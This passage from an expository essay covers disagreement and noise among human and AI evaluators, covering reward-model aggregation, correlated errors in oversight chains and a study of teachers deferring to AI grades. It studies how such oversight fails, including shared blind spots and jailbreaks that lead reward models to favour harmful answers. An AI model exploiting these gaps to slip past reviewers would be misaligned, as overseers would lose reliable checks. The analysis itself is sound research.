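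A comparison may also be hard because the two answers are nearly equal in value, or because they differ in a way that is hard to notice. More careful reading would help only in the second case, but *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) shows that standard reward models treat both cases alike.

The psychiatrists' scores for "boundaries and ethical disclaimers" show how differently two people can read one criterion. Expert C gave a high score only if the answer reminded users that it came from an AI and not a professional, and gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2. Expert A was satisfied if the answer didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Of the 170 answers that A gave a 4, C gave 163 a 2. If the instructions had specified whether an answer needed an explicit reminder, their scores would probably have been much closer. They might still have disagreed about whether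 chatbots *should* give that reminder, which is a difference in values.

In interviews, the psychiatrists described different priorities. Expert A looked first for anything that could hurt the user, Expert B worried that a safe but cold answer would put people off seeking help, and Expert C emphasised cultural context. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreement reflects coherent clinical philosophies rather than error. The consistent differences in the psychiatrists' scores are better evidence for this than the interviews, because people can give convincing reasons for choices they never made.

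The paper is unclear about what Expert C's high scores on two harm factors mean. It interprets them as a sign that C saw more danger in the answers, but it also describes 5 as the best score on every factor. If 5 was best, C thought the answers were safer than the other experts did, and so was not uniformly strict.

Many differences in preference are about taste. In the conflicts that Zhang and colleagues examined, length was a factor in 38% of those from MultiPref and 44% of those from HelpSteer2, while the choice between complying and refusing was a factor in only 5% and 4%. Three of the researchers sorted a sample of the conflicts by cause and agreed only moderately (kappa about 0.6).

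An organisation can begin to separate the four causes by repeating some cases and by rewriting the criterion.

| Cause | Likely result when the same person judges again | What would reduce the disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | The verdict may change, even on an easy case | More time per case, or attention checks |
| A hard case | The verdict may change, but easy cases stay the same | Missing facts, or more evaluators |
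| Different readings | The verdict stays the same | A more specific criterion |
| Different values | The verdict stays the same | Persuasion, or a decision about whose standard applies |

Neither the physicians nor the psychiatrists judged the same answer twice, so nobody knows how much of their disagreement would have disappeared on a second reading.

### Measuring noise

In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein define noise as unwanted variation in judgements of the same problem. A review at Econlib repeats one of their examples, a 1977 survey of 47 judges whose recommended sentences for the same burglary ranged from 30 days to five years in prison.

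Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein divide the noise in such a system into *level noise* and *pattern noise*. Level noise comes from differences in how severe people are on average. Pattern noise comes from differences in which cases people judge strictly. Some pattern noise is stable, and some is *occasion noise*, which comes from passing influences such as tiredness or mood.

In this invented example, three reviewers score how harmful three outputs are from 0 to 10.

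| | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Reviewer's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 5 | 8 | 6 |
| Ben | 3 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Cara | 1 | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| Output's average | 3 | 5 | 7 | 5 |

The total noise is the average squared distance between each score and the average for that output, which is 1.33. The reviewers' averages differ from the overall average by 1, 0 and −1, so level noise is (1 + 0 + 1) / 3, or 0.67. The remaining 0.67 is pattern noise. If Ana differed from the group only by being one point harsher, she would have scored the outputs 4, 6 and 8. Someone would have to ask her to score the outputs again to find out how much of her pattern is occasion noise.

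Error also includes *bias*, which is how far the group's average is from the right score. If the right scores were 2, 4 and 6, the group's bias would be one point, and the average squared error would be 1² + 1.33, or 2.33. Correcting for each reviewer's usual severity would remove the 0.67 of level noise. Averaging the three reviewers' scores would remove all 1.33 of the noise but leave the bias.

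Borgohain and Mariathas apply this scheme to HealthBench. Differences in physicians' overall severity account for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. Removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians lowered the disagreement rate by just 0.06 percentage points, so replacing a few harsh or lenient people would barely reduce disagreement. Differences between the written criteria account for another 15.8% of the variation. Borgohain and Mariathas attribute the remaining 81.8% to pattern and occasion noise.

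That overstates the noise, because the statistical model has no term for the individual case, so the 81.8% also includes real differences in whether answers meet a criterion. The disagreement rate allows a rough correction, since for yes-or-no verdicts the variance within a case is half the rate at which pairs of physicians disagree. Pairs disagreed about 22% of the time, which gives 0.11, or about 61% of the total variance of 0.18. Pattern and occasion noise therefore account for around 58% of the variation, and differences between cases that physicians agree on account for about 39%. Workplace ratings may be noisier still. Sibony told McKinsey Quarterly that only about a quarter of a performance rating reflects actual performance.

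These calculations show where variation occurs but not why. Expert C's low scores for boundaries count as level noise, yet they came from a deliberate standard. Stable pattern noise may also come from values that an organisation wants its reviewers to apply. Occasion noise is much harder to defend, since few people want a verdict to depend on the reviewer's mood.

### Majority votes over three options

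Suppose three reviewers have to decide whether a chatbot should answer a risky request in full, answer it in part or refuse it.

| Reviewer | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Full answer | Partial answer | Refusal |
| Ben | Partial answer | Refusal | Full answer |
| Cara | Refusal | Full answer | Partial answer |

Ana and Cara prefer a full answer to a partial one. Ana and Ben prefer a partial answer to a refusal. Ben and Cara prefer a refusal to a full answer. Each reviewer ranks the three options consistently, but the majority's preferences form a cycle.

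Whoever sets the order of the votes can therefore choose the result. If the reviewers first vote between a full and a partial answer, the full answer wins but then loses to refusal. If they first vote between a partial answer and refusal, the partial answer wins but then loses to the full answer. A supervisor who hears only the final result would not know that a different order would have changed it.

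Xing found a similar cyclic component in people's votes on Chatbot Arena, a website for comparing chatbots, and it was larger than chance would explain. Xing attributes it to limited attention, so it need not come from conflicting values.

In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that changing the voting rule cannot solve every problem of this kind. Suppose two or more people rank at least three options, and they want a rule that turns any possible set of rankings into one group ranking. No rule can satisfy all of these conditions:

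- If everyone prefers X to Y, the group ranking puts X above Y.
- The group's order of X and Y depends only on how each person orders X and Y.
- No one person's preferences always decide the group ranking.

In *Lecture 8* of his course on RLHF, Nathan Lambert cites the theorem as one of the limits on combining many people's preferences into one. But with only two options, such as allowing or blocking an output, majority rule satisfies all three conditions. With more options, cycles cannot occur among an odd number of reviewers if everyone places the options on the same line and prefers those closer to their own favourite. Cara breaks this pattern by preferring both extremes to the compromise, perhaps because she thinks a partial answer misleads people.

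Arrow's theorem applies to rankings, not to scores that record how strongly people feel. Scores offer a way around it only if a 4 from one person means the same as a 4 from another. The psychiatrists' scores for boundaries suggest that the meaning of a score can differ greatly between people, even after training. The theorem also doesn't imply that all rules are equally bad. An organisation has to decide which condition it can most easily give up.

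### Reasons or verdicts?

Majority votes can also conflict when the final choice is yes or no. Suppose the policy is to block an output only if it is harmful *and* lacks sufficient benefit. Three reviewers each apply the policy correctly to their own findings.

| | Is it harmful? | Does it lack sufficient benefit? | Should we block it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
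| Cara | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The philosopher Philip Pettit called this the *discursive dilemma*. If the reviewers send only their verdicts to the layer above, that layer receives a two-to-one vote to allow the output. If they instead send their findings on the two reasons, and the layer above applies the policy to the majority's findings, it blocks the output. Each reviewer's judgements are consistent, but an auditor who compared the majority's findings with its verdict would think the panel had ignored the policy.

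With this policy, voting on reasons blocks every output that voting on verdicts would block, and sometimes more. Any reviewer who votes to block must accept both reasons, so a majority for blocking is also a majority for each reason. If every combination of answers were equally likely, three reviewers would face the dilemma in 6 of 64 cases, or about 9%. Real reviewers' answers are not random, so the true rate could be higher or lower.

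Voting on reasons makes the decision easier to explain and check against the policy. If the policy later changes, for example by dropping the exception for beneficial outputs, the layer above can reuse the findings. But here, voting on reasons blocks an output that most reviewers thought should be allowed. It also gives Ben a motive to misreport, because he could get the output allowed by answering "not harmful".

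Either method can be reasonable, but the organisation should choose one before it sees the cases. Otherwise, people in the upper layer can pick whichever method gives the answer they want. If they receive both the reasons and the verdicts, they can at least notice the conflict.

### How reward models combine preferences

Training a reward model combines many people's choices into one ranking. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects those choices but isn't in the model's input, such as who the rater was or which instructions they followed. It proves that, with hidden context, standard preference learning ranks answers by a voting rule called *Borda count*.

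An answer's Borda count is its average chance of winning a comparison against the other answers. With n answers, and counting a comparison of an answer with itself as a half, the formula is:

BC(a) = (1/n) × the sum, over every answer b, of P(a beats b)

Training adjusts each answer's score until its predicted wins match its wins in the data. A higher score always means more predicted wins, so answers that win more often end up with higher scores. The proof assumes that data is unlimited, that every pair of answers is compared equally often, and that the model can give any answer any score. Real training only approximates this.

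The result can differ from a majority vote. Suppose 60% of raters rank a short answer first, a detailed one second and a padded one last. The other 40% rank the detailed answer first, the padded one second and the short one last. The short answer wins 60% of its comparisons with each of the others. The detailed answer wins 40% of its comparisons with the short one and 100% with the padded one, which averages to 70%. The reward model therefore ranks the detailed answer first, although most raters prefer the short one.

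If the developers remove the padded answer from the data, the short answer comes first. So the order of the short and detailed answers depends on a third answer that nobody likes best, which breaks Arrow's second condition. Raters can exploit this dependence by misreporting their preferences. If the 60% claim to prefer the padded answer to the detailed one, the detailed answer's average falls to 40% and the short answer wins.

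Borda count also ignores how much an answer matters to each person. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US scheme for students from low-income families. Suppose 80% of users lose 1 point of benefit from seeing the information and 20% gain 10. Including it would help users by 1.2 points on average, but answers that include it lose 80% of comparisons, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

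More comparisons would not fix this, because each one records which answer a person prefers but not by how much. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone. Preference learning does rank answers by average benefit if hidden context only adds the same kind of independent random variation to every answer. Conflicting needs are therefore more dangerous than ordinary random mistakes. But giving more weight to people with extreme preferences could let a small group impose its views on everyone else.

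### Majority labels or preserved disagreement?

Developers often reduce several ratings to a majority label before training. This is simple, and some decisions need a single answer, since a moderator must either remove a post or leave it up. But the majority label is the same whether raters voted five to none or three to two. If 60% of all potential raters would call an output harmful, a random panel of five will label it harmful only 68% of the time, and two such panels will give opposite labels 43% of the time. Simulations with PluriHarms showed that removing some raters can also flip a label.

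Zhang and colleagues found that reward models trained on majority labels were about as decisive when raters disagreed as when they agreed. Training on every individual rating did not fix this. They then trained models to predict a range of scores for each answer, and tested how well these could identify pairs of answers that divided raters. On a measure where guessing scores 0.5, detection on MultiPref rose from 0.46 to 0.62, with no loss of accuracy in predicting preferences. On HelpSteer2, the best detector scored 0.65, up from 0.48, but was about two points less accurate at predicting preferences. Such models could flag some contested pairs for people to examine, but would miss many.

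AI judges have a similar problem. The judge that Zhang and colleagues tested on MultiPref named a winner about as often when raters' preferences conflicted (74% of pairs) as when raters agreed (73%). In a separate benchmark, they found 21 divisive prompts where some models complied and others refused, and the benchmark's AI judge always preferred compliance. A model trained to refuse contested requests would score worse on that benchmark, whether or not refusing them is reasonable.

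Siththaranjan and colleagues used predicted ranges to make a reward model more cautious. Half of their training data was judgements of helpfulness and half was judgements of harmlessness, but they did not label which was which. They then tested reward models on *jailbreaks*, prompts that trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A standard reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one for 25.1% of these prompts. A model that predicted a range of scores for each answer, and used the bottom of that range, did so for 13.4%. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the standard model.

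The improvement came from the cautious rule, not from preserving disagreement alone. Without that rule, the same model preferred the harmful answer for 32.1% of prompts. Someone still has to decide how much weight to give an unfavourable judgement, and a rule that suits dangerous requests might make a chatbot too cautious about harmless ones.

Another approach is to predict each person's judgement separately. Li and colleagues gave GPT-5 one rater's scores for 100 prompts and asked it to predict that rater's scores for 50 more. Its predictions were off by an average of 19.5 points on the 100-point scale, compared with 25.6 when it had seen only the group's average scores. Personal predictions could help a chatbot adapt its tone or level of detail to a user. They are less useful for deciding whether to release a model or publish a post, because those decisions affect many people.

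Preserving disagreement also requires several ratings per case. In HealthBench, only two physicians rated 94% of cases, so most disagreements were one-against-one ties, which give little idea of how a larger group would divide. Organisations that preserve every rating will also keep careless ones.

The better default is to store individual ratings and the reasons for them, then openly choose a rule for each decision. A company might use a majority vote for style, a stricter rule for dangerous content and human review for close votes. It can later change the rule without collecting new ratings, which it couldn't do if it had kept only the majority label. Before treating a split as a difference in values, it should check whether a clearer criterion would remove it. The two psychiatrists' disagreement over boundaries, for example, came partly from ambiguous instructions.

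## How does inconsistency pass through a chain of reviewers?

After one layer of evaluators reaches a verdict, the layer above may correct it, miss its errors or add new ones. Few experiments test more than one such step, so the rates below are invented unless they come from a named study. They show how a chain would behave under certain assumptions and are not estimates of any real chain.

### Errors that every layer misses

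Suppose three reviewers check every output in turn, and any of them can stop a bad one. Each catches 70% of bad outputs, and their misses are *independent*, meaning that one reviewer's miss doesn't change the chance that the next will miss. The first reviewer lets through 30% of bad outputs. The second misses 30% of those, leaving 9%, and the third misses 30% of the remainder, leaving 2.7%. In general, n independent reviewers who each miss a share m together miss mⁿ.

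Now suppose that 20% of bad outputs have a fault that none of the three reviewers can recognise, perhaps because they all took the same training course. This is a *shared blind spot*. Each reviewer independently catches 87.5% of the other bad outputs. Each still catches 70% overall (0.8 × 0.875), so a manager who tested them one at a time would see no difference from the first team. But the chain misses 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125³, or about 20.2%, of bad outputs, more than seven times the first team's rate.

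| Number of reviewers | Missed if independent | Missed with the shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 21.3% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 20.2% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 20.0% |

In the second team, the third reviewer catches only about 5% of the bad outputs that reach them, compared with 70% in the first team. A fifth of all bad outputs get through the second team, but a manager who noticed how little the third reviewer found might conclude that the lower layers had left almost nothing to find.

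Training the second team to catch 95% of the faults they can recognise would barely help, because the chain would still miss 20.0%. Halving the blind spot would reduce the misses to about 10.2%, even if the reviewers got no better at anything else.

Few faults are completely invisible to everyone, but reviewers' misses are related even when some faults are merely harder to see than others. Engineers met this problem when they built safety-critical software in several separate versions, hoping that the versions would fail on different inputs. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* credits Eckhardt and Lee with the key insight, which is that if inputs vary in difficulty, the versions' failures cannot be independent. For two equally good reviewers, the result is:

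share missed by both = (average miss rate)² + variance of the miss rate across faults

Suppose each reviewer misses 10% of the easy faults and 50% of the hard ones, and there are equally many of each. The average miss rate is again 30%, but two reviewers together miss 13% of the faults instead of 9%, and three miss 6.3% instead of 2.7%. These rates are higher even though no reviewer has a blind spot or has influenced another.

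In an experiment that the engineer Ganssle describes on his blog, programmers who worked separately made related mistakes. Each wrote a small program for the same problem, which involved radar images of missiles, and the researchers rejected the assumption of independent errors at the 99% confidence level. Several of the shared faults came from a poor grasp of geometry or of how computers round numbers. The researchers limited their conclusion to that one problem, but the causes of these faults are ordinary, and reviewers with the same education could easily share gaps in knowledge too.

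### Condorcet's jury theorem

Independence also makes large panels look reliable in theory. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet proved a theorem about groups that decide by majority vote between two options, one of which is correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives its two premises as that each member has the same probability of being right, which is above one half, and that members are right or wrong independently of one another. It follows that adding members (keeping the number odd) makes the majority more reliable, and that its chance of being right approaches 100% as the group grows.

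If each member is right 70% of the time, a majority of three is right 78.4% of the time and a majority of eleven 92.2%. With the shared blind spot, where everyone is wrong on the same 20% of questions, a majority of three is still right 76.6% of the time, but adding members can never raise that above 80%.

Voting separately or in secret does not make votes independent in Condorcet's sense. The encyclopedia lists several common causes that can affect people who never meet, including shared evidence, concepts, methods, and distractions such as heat or noise. If a convincing witness lies, every juror is more likely to be wrong.

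The theorem doesn't apply to the blind-spot example even if each type of fault is considered separately. The reviewers' errors are then independent within each type, though only trivially so for the faults they can't recognise. But the theorem also requires reviewers to be right more often than not on each type, and they are always wrong about the faults they can't recognise. Dietrich (2008), in *The Premises of Condorcet's Jury Theorem Are Not Simultaneously Justified*, argues that this difficulty is general. Independence becomes more plausible as one accounts for more of the shared causes that influence people's judgments, but some of those causes will be misleading, and people facing them will usually be wrong. The encyclopedia therefore rejects the idea that huge groups are infallible, but defends the claim that larger groups tend to do better.

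Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, measured how far the errors of AI judges go together. They had 28 language models approve or reject items in four tasks, such as reviewing code and checking mathematical solutions. Among openly available models from different families, the correlation between two models' errors averaged about 0.6, on a scale that estimates the underlying tendency behind yes-or-no votes. For repeated runs of the same model the median was 1.00, so asking one model three times added almost nothing. In a simplified version of their model, the error rate of an unlimited panel that decides by majority is:

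error floor = Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ)

Here p is each judge's accuracy, ρ is the correlation, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With p = 0.8 and ρ = 0.6, the floor is about 14%, compared with a 20% error rate for a single judge. The study did not test human reviewers, so the 0.6 can't be assumed to apply to them. It could matter to an organisation that replaces some human layers with models, especially since *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

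#### How reassuring is a unanimous verdict?

Three independent reviewers who are each right 70% of the time will all be right on 34.3% of questions and all be wrong on 2.7%, so a unanimous verdict is correct about 93% of the time. With the shared blind spot, they are all right on 53.6% of questions and all wrong on 20.2%, so a unanimous verdict is correct only 73% of the time, which is hardly better than a single reviewer's verdict. Yet the team with the shared blind spot looks more impressive, because it is unanimous on 74% of questions, compared with only 37% for the independent team.

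Disagreement can also be misleading, because even a very reliable panel is often divided. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) calculated in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* that with 20 independent advisers who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right in more than 99.999% of cases, but at least two advisers dissent in about 61%. A supervisor who treated every split in such a panel as a sign of trouble would raise false alarms most of the time.

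Sasahara and colleagues suggest comparing how often a panel splits with how often independent members of the same accuracy would split. Too few splits may mean that the members make the same errors. Easy questions also produce agreement, so the comparison has to allow for them. It also requires knowing how accurate the members are, which an organisation can find out only for cases with a known answer.

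### Standards passed down the chain

Reviewers in a chain pass their verdicts up and learn the standards for those verdicts from the people above them. Suppose the author of a moderation policy has answered a long list of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a post may quote a slur to report abuse. The author teaches a trainer, who teaches a team leader, who teaches a moderator. At each of these three links, the learner gives the same answer as the teacher on 80% of the questions.

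We can calculate how often the moderator agrees with the author if we make three further assumptions: each person learns only from the person directly above, a "yes" is as likely to turn into a "no" as a "no" is to turn into a "yes", and each link changes answers independently of the others.

Let a be the agreement across one link and Pₙ the agreement between the two ends of n links. After one more link, the ends agree if they agreed before and the new link preserves the answer, or if they disagreed before and the new link reverses it:

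Pₙ₊₁ = a × Pₙ + (1 − a) × (1 − Pₙ)

Subtracting one half from both sides shows that each link multiplies the distance from 50% by 2a − 1. Since a chain with no links has perfect agreement, this gives:

Pₙ = (1 + (2a − 1)ⁿ) / 2

With a = 0.8, agreement is 80% after one link, 68% after two and 60.8% after three. After ten links it is 50.3%, so the answer of the person at the bottom matches the original about as often as a coin toss would. Direct counting also gives 60.8% for three links: all three preserve the answer 51.2% of the time, and exactly two reverse it, restoring the original, 9.6% of the time.

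If "yes" and "no" are equally common, Cohen's kappa between the author and the moderator is the product of the kappas of the links, here 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 0.22. For the moderator to agree with the author on 80% of questions across three links, each link would need about 92% agreement.

#### Williamson's loss of control

Economists have studied a similar decline in companies. Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, argued that cumulative loss of control limits how large a firm can usefully grow. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn (2015) quote his argument at length in *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability*. Williamson defined control as the fraction of a superior's intentions that a subordinate effectively carries out. If that fraction is *a* for every pair of adjacent layers, a firm with *n* layers carries out *a*ⁿ⁻¹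 of what its top layer intended.

With a = 0.8, four layers therefore carry out 51.2% of the top layer's intentions. This is less than the 60.8% agreement in the moderation example, where two reversals cancelled out on 9.6% of questions. Williamson assumed that a lost intention is never restored. That is reasonable for detailed instructions, because a second mistake is very unlikely to recover the original, but when there are only two possible answers, it always does. His formula also fits yes-or-no standards that drift in one direction. If cautious managers change 20% of "allow" answers to "remove" at each link, and never the reverse, 51.2% of the original "allow" answers survive three links.

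Williamson drew on the psychologist Frederic Bartlett's experiments with *serial reproduction*, in which each person passes on what they received from the previous one. In one series, 18 people each copied the previous person's drawing, and an owl became a recognisable cat. *Bartlett revisited* directly compared serial reproduction with asking one person to recall the same list of words repeatedly. Recall stayed constant when one person repeated the task but declined markedly when the words passed from person to person. A chain of people who are each consistent with themselves can therefore still lose much of what it passes on.

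Removing layers also has a drawback, because each manager then has more people to supervise. In an example from van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, a firm with 100 workers needs three layers if each manager supervises ten people, and four if each supervises five. If a is 0.8 when managers supervise ten people, the two links in the three-layer firm preserve 64% of the top's intentions. The four-layer firm has three links, so it preserves more only if the extra attention raises a above about 0.86.

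Others have disputed whether control must decline in this way. Calvo and Wellisz argued in 1978 that the limit on a firm's size depends on how it supervises people, and disappears if employees cannot tell when they are being watched. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reject this and cite a mathematical refutation. Whoever is right about firms, surprise checks remedy slack effort, but a moderator who has misunderstood a rule may misapply it just as diligently when watched.

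### False alarms

The three reviewers who missed 2.7% of bad outputs could each stop an output alone, and the calculation ignored the good outputs they stopped by mistake. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, Sah and Stiglitz (1986) analysed the trade-off between these two errors in organisations that choose between projects. In what they call a *hierarchy*, a project goes ahead only if every layer approves it. In a *polyarchy*, a project that one unit rejects can go to another, and one approval is enough.

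Suppose a reviewer approves a good output with probability g and a bad one with probability b. If reviewers judge independently, Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, give these results for n layers:

- If every layer must approve, the chain approves gⁿ of good outputs and bⁿ of bad ones.
- If any layer may approve, the chain approves 1 − (1 − g)ⁿ of good outputs and 1 − (1 − b)ⁿ of bad ones.

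The table applies them to 900 good and 100 bad outputs, with g = 0.9 and b = 0.3. It also includes a committee of three that decides by majority.

| Rule | Good outputs rejected | Bad outputs approved | Reviews needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 90 | 30 | 1,000 |
| All three must approve | 244 | 3 | 2,578 |
| Two of three must approve | 25 | 22 | 3,000 |
| Any of the three may approve | 1 | 66 | 1,218 |

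Requiring every layer to approve almost eliminates bad approvals, but it rejects more than a quarter of the good outputs and makes the most mistakes in total. It is better than a majority vote only if approving a bad output does at least 12 times as much damage as rejecting a good one. That could easily be true of instructions for making a weapon, but is unlikely for a mildly rude joke.

The chains need fewer reviews than the committee because they stop early. When every layer must approve, the second reviewer sees only what the first approved. However, Sah and Stiglitz point out that reviewing in sequence may cause delays, which a committee avoids by having everyone judge at once.

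With only two reviewers, the designs lead to different decisions exactly when the reviewers disagree. In this example, they would disagree about 162 of the good outputs and 42 of the bad ones. An output with a mixed review is therefore good about 79% of the time, and an organisation should approve it unless approving a bad output is at least about four times as harmful as rejecting a good one. If bad outputs were more common, a mixed review would be a stronger reason to reject.

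An organisation may be using either design without having chosen it, because the design depends on which verdicts are sent to the next layer. When only removals are reviewed again, because users appeal against them, a post stays up as soon as one layer allows it. This protects users whose posts were harmless but gives harmful posts several chances to be allowed. The rule that two people must confirm a biometric match has the opposite effect, because either person can block the action.

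Li and Hai show that shared errors weaken the main protection each design offers. If the three reviewers all miss the same 20% of bad outputs, requiring all of them to approve lets through 20 of the 100 instead of 3. If they all wrongly reject the same 5% of good outputs, requiring only one approval still rejects 45 of the 900 instead of 1.

In their tests on language models, Li and Hai compared majority voting with thresholds based on the relative severity of the two kinds of error. Using these thresholds reduced the average loss by about 13%, even when the calculation wrongly assumed that the judges' errors were independent. Accounting for correlation between the errors brought the total reduction to about 16%, so at least for those models, it mattered less than weighing the severity of each kind of error.

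All these calculations hold g and b fixed when layers are added, which may be unrealistic. In a 1985 version of their article, Sah and Stiglitz compare a polyarchy, in which each unit chooses the standard that maximises its own profit, with a hierarchy whose layers maximise the profit of the whole organisation. The units in the polyarchy set the stricter standard, partly because nobody will check what they approve. Suppose each reviewer in the chain where every layer must approve becomes more lenient, raising g to 0.95 and b to 0.4. The chain then approves 6 bad outputs instead of 3 but rejects 128 good ones instead of 244. Such leniency can be sensible, though reviewers may also become lenient for worse reasons.

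### How noise hides agreement with a standard

A supervisor who wants to know whether a reviewer follows the right standard will usually compare the reviewer's scores with somebody else's. Random variation in either set of scores makes the match look worse than it is. The psychologist Charles Spearman described this effect, called *attenuation*, in 1904:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the reviewer × reliability of the standard)

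*Reliability* is the share of the variation in scores that reflects stable differences between cases rather than random error. The true correlation cannot exceed 1, so the highest correlation the supervisor can expect to observe is the square root of the reliability.

Suppose an auditor compares a reviewer's harm scores, which have a reliability of 0.5, with an expert panel's scores, which have a reliability of 0.8. Even if both apply the same standard, their scores will correlate at only about 0.63. A company that required a correlation of 0.7 would fail most such reviewers, even if they shared the panel's standard. If the auditor observes a correlation of 0.44, the true correlation is about 0.7.

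Averaging several scores for each case raises the highest correlation we can expect with the panel. If four scores each have a reliability of 0.5 and their errors are independent, their average has a reliability of 0.8 (4 × 0.5 / (1 + 3 × 0.5)), and the highest correlation we can expect becomes 0.8. If the reviewer remembers the first score and repeats it, the errors are not independent and the gain is smaller.

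Attenuation may also explain part of the weak link between people's stated values and their behaviour. In the Dutch study of values, scores from neighbouring rounds correlated at 0.53. If that is roughly the questionnaire's reliability, and a single act has a reliability of 0.3, then a true correlation of 0.5 will appear as 0.2.

Inconsistency also limits how often reviewers can agree on yes-or-no verdicts. Suppose two reviewers hold the same view of every case, but each departs from it at random 15% of the time. They will agree with each other on 74.5% of cases (0.85² + 0.15²). Each will match their own earlier verdicts equally often, which is close to the consistency that Abercrombie and colleagues measured. Reviewers this inconsistent would disagree on about a quarter of cases even if they had the same standards.

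The formula for attenuation assumes that the random errors in the two sets of scores are unrelated. If the reviewer and the panel both see the same AI recommendation before they judge, the recommendation may shift their scores in the same direction. Their correlation can then exceed the ceiling the formula predicts, and the supervisor will overestimate how well the reviewer understands the standard.

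### Written rules, discussion and different evidence

In practice, reviewers rarely learn only from the layer directly above them. If the moderator in the earlier example reads the policy itself and interprets it as its author would on 80% of questions, the two agree on 80% however many managers stand between them. A written rule therefore prevents much of the decline that Williamson described. But if the wording is ambiguous, the trainer, the team leader and the moderator may all misread it in the same way on the same 20% of questions. They will then agree with one another perfectly, and none of them will notice that they have departed from the author's meaning. Such a chain drifts less than the formula predicts but misses more errors than the 2.7% figure implies.

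Discussion among reviewers can help or harm, depending on the decision rule. If three independent reviewers each catch 70% of errors, exactly one of them catches the error in 18.9% of cases. Suppose they talk before recording their verdicts. If any one reviewer can block an output, and the other two talk a lone objector out of it half the time, the share of errors they miss rises from 2.7% to about 12%. If they decide by majority, and a lone objector persuades a colleague half the time, the share they miss falls from 21.6% to about 12%. An organisation can keep the benefits of both independent judgment and discussion by having reviewers record one verdict before they talk and another afterwards.

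Layers that see different evidence may do better or worse than layers whose errors are independent. A moderator who reads single posts might catch every threat but miss coordinated campaigns, while an analyst who studies whole accounts catches the campaigns but misses isolated threats. Each could miss 30% of all violations and the pair could still miss none, whereas two reviewers with the same miss rates and independent errors would miss 9%. But an upper layer that sees only a short summary may catch very little. If three reviewers err independently and each catches 70% of the errors that reach them, the chain misses 2.7%. If the third catches only 10%, the chain misses 8.1%.

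Reviewers may also disagree because they have seen different evidence. A hospital committee that has studied two years of results may rightly reject a judgement that a radiologist made from one scan. The formulas for drift would count this as a loss of agreement, even though the committee disagrees because it knows more.

An organisation can estimate how often both layers miss the same errors by planting known errors and counting how many get past both. The layers' separate catch rates aren't enough to work this out. The test can't cover the kinds of error that nobody in the organisation would recognise, because nobody there could plant them.

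## Does a second reviewer catch what the first one missed?

The experiment that most closely resembles two neighbouring links of an oversight chain comes from Greek schools. In the preregistered study *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 teachers to check a score that someone else, or a machine, had supposedly given a student.

Each teacher saw one exercise with five answers, a checklist marking every answer right or wrong, and a score of 5 out of 10. The score was always wrong, either too harsh because the work deserved 8 or too lenient because it deserved 2. The researchers also randomly attributed the score to either an AI system or a human colleague. Each teacher then gave their own mark. The outcome, the *grading fairness gap*, is the distance between that mark and the one the checklist implied. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged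 would have a gap of three points.

When the score was harsh, the gap averaged 1.38 points with the colleague label and 1.58 with the AI label. After adjusting for the teachers' subject, county and background, the researchers estimate that the AI label widened the gap by 0.30 points, or 22%. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.10 to 0.50, so the direction of the effect is much clearer than its size.

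When the score was lenient, the label made no significant difference (1.81 points for AI and 1.93 for a colleague). The label may still have mattered, because the interval includes an effect as large as the one for harsh scores. A combined analysis, though, found that the label's effect differed between harsh and lenient scores.

The label on a score mattered less than the amount of error teachers left uncorrected under either label. Even when they thought a colleague had given the score, the average remaining gap was nearly half the original error for harsh scores and almost two-thirds for lenient ones, although teachers could have worked out the right score from the checklist. Some may have had their own reasons for giving a different mark, since several commented that grading should take account of illness, learning difficulties or a student's family.

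On average, the teachers were neutral about whether AI can grade fairly (0.03 on a scale from −5 to +5), somewhat unwilling to let it grade (−1.03), and inclined to consider AI grading ethically unacceptable (−1.33). In an interview for *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* (Dolan, 2026), Megalokonomou said that distrust had not made them more vigilant. Hiring sceptics to review AI may therefore help an organisation less than it expects, much as knowing an evaluator's general values helps it little.

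It is less clear why teachers deferred. Goulas and colleagues attribute most of the effect to teachers seeing the AI as a more able grader when it was harsh. But they also report that teachers rated the AI as less able than a colleague in both scenarios, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation. Teachers also gave these ratings after grading, so a teacher who had barely changed the score might have rated its source generously to justify the decision.

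A more basic limit is that the experiment did not test an oversight chain. Each teacher checked a judgement labelled as either a colleague's or an AI's. No teacher checked someone else's review of an AI's work, and nobody checked the teachers. Each teacher also made only one decision about an invented error. The study supports the claim that a second reviewer's corrections depend on who seems to have made the first judgement, but we can only guess at the effect of adding a third person.

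### Two people watching the same machine

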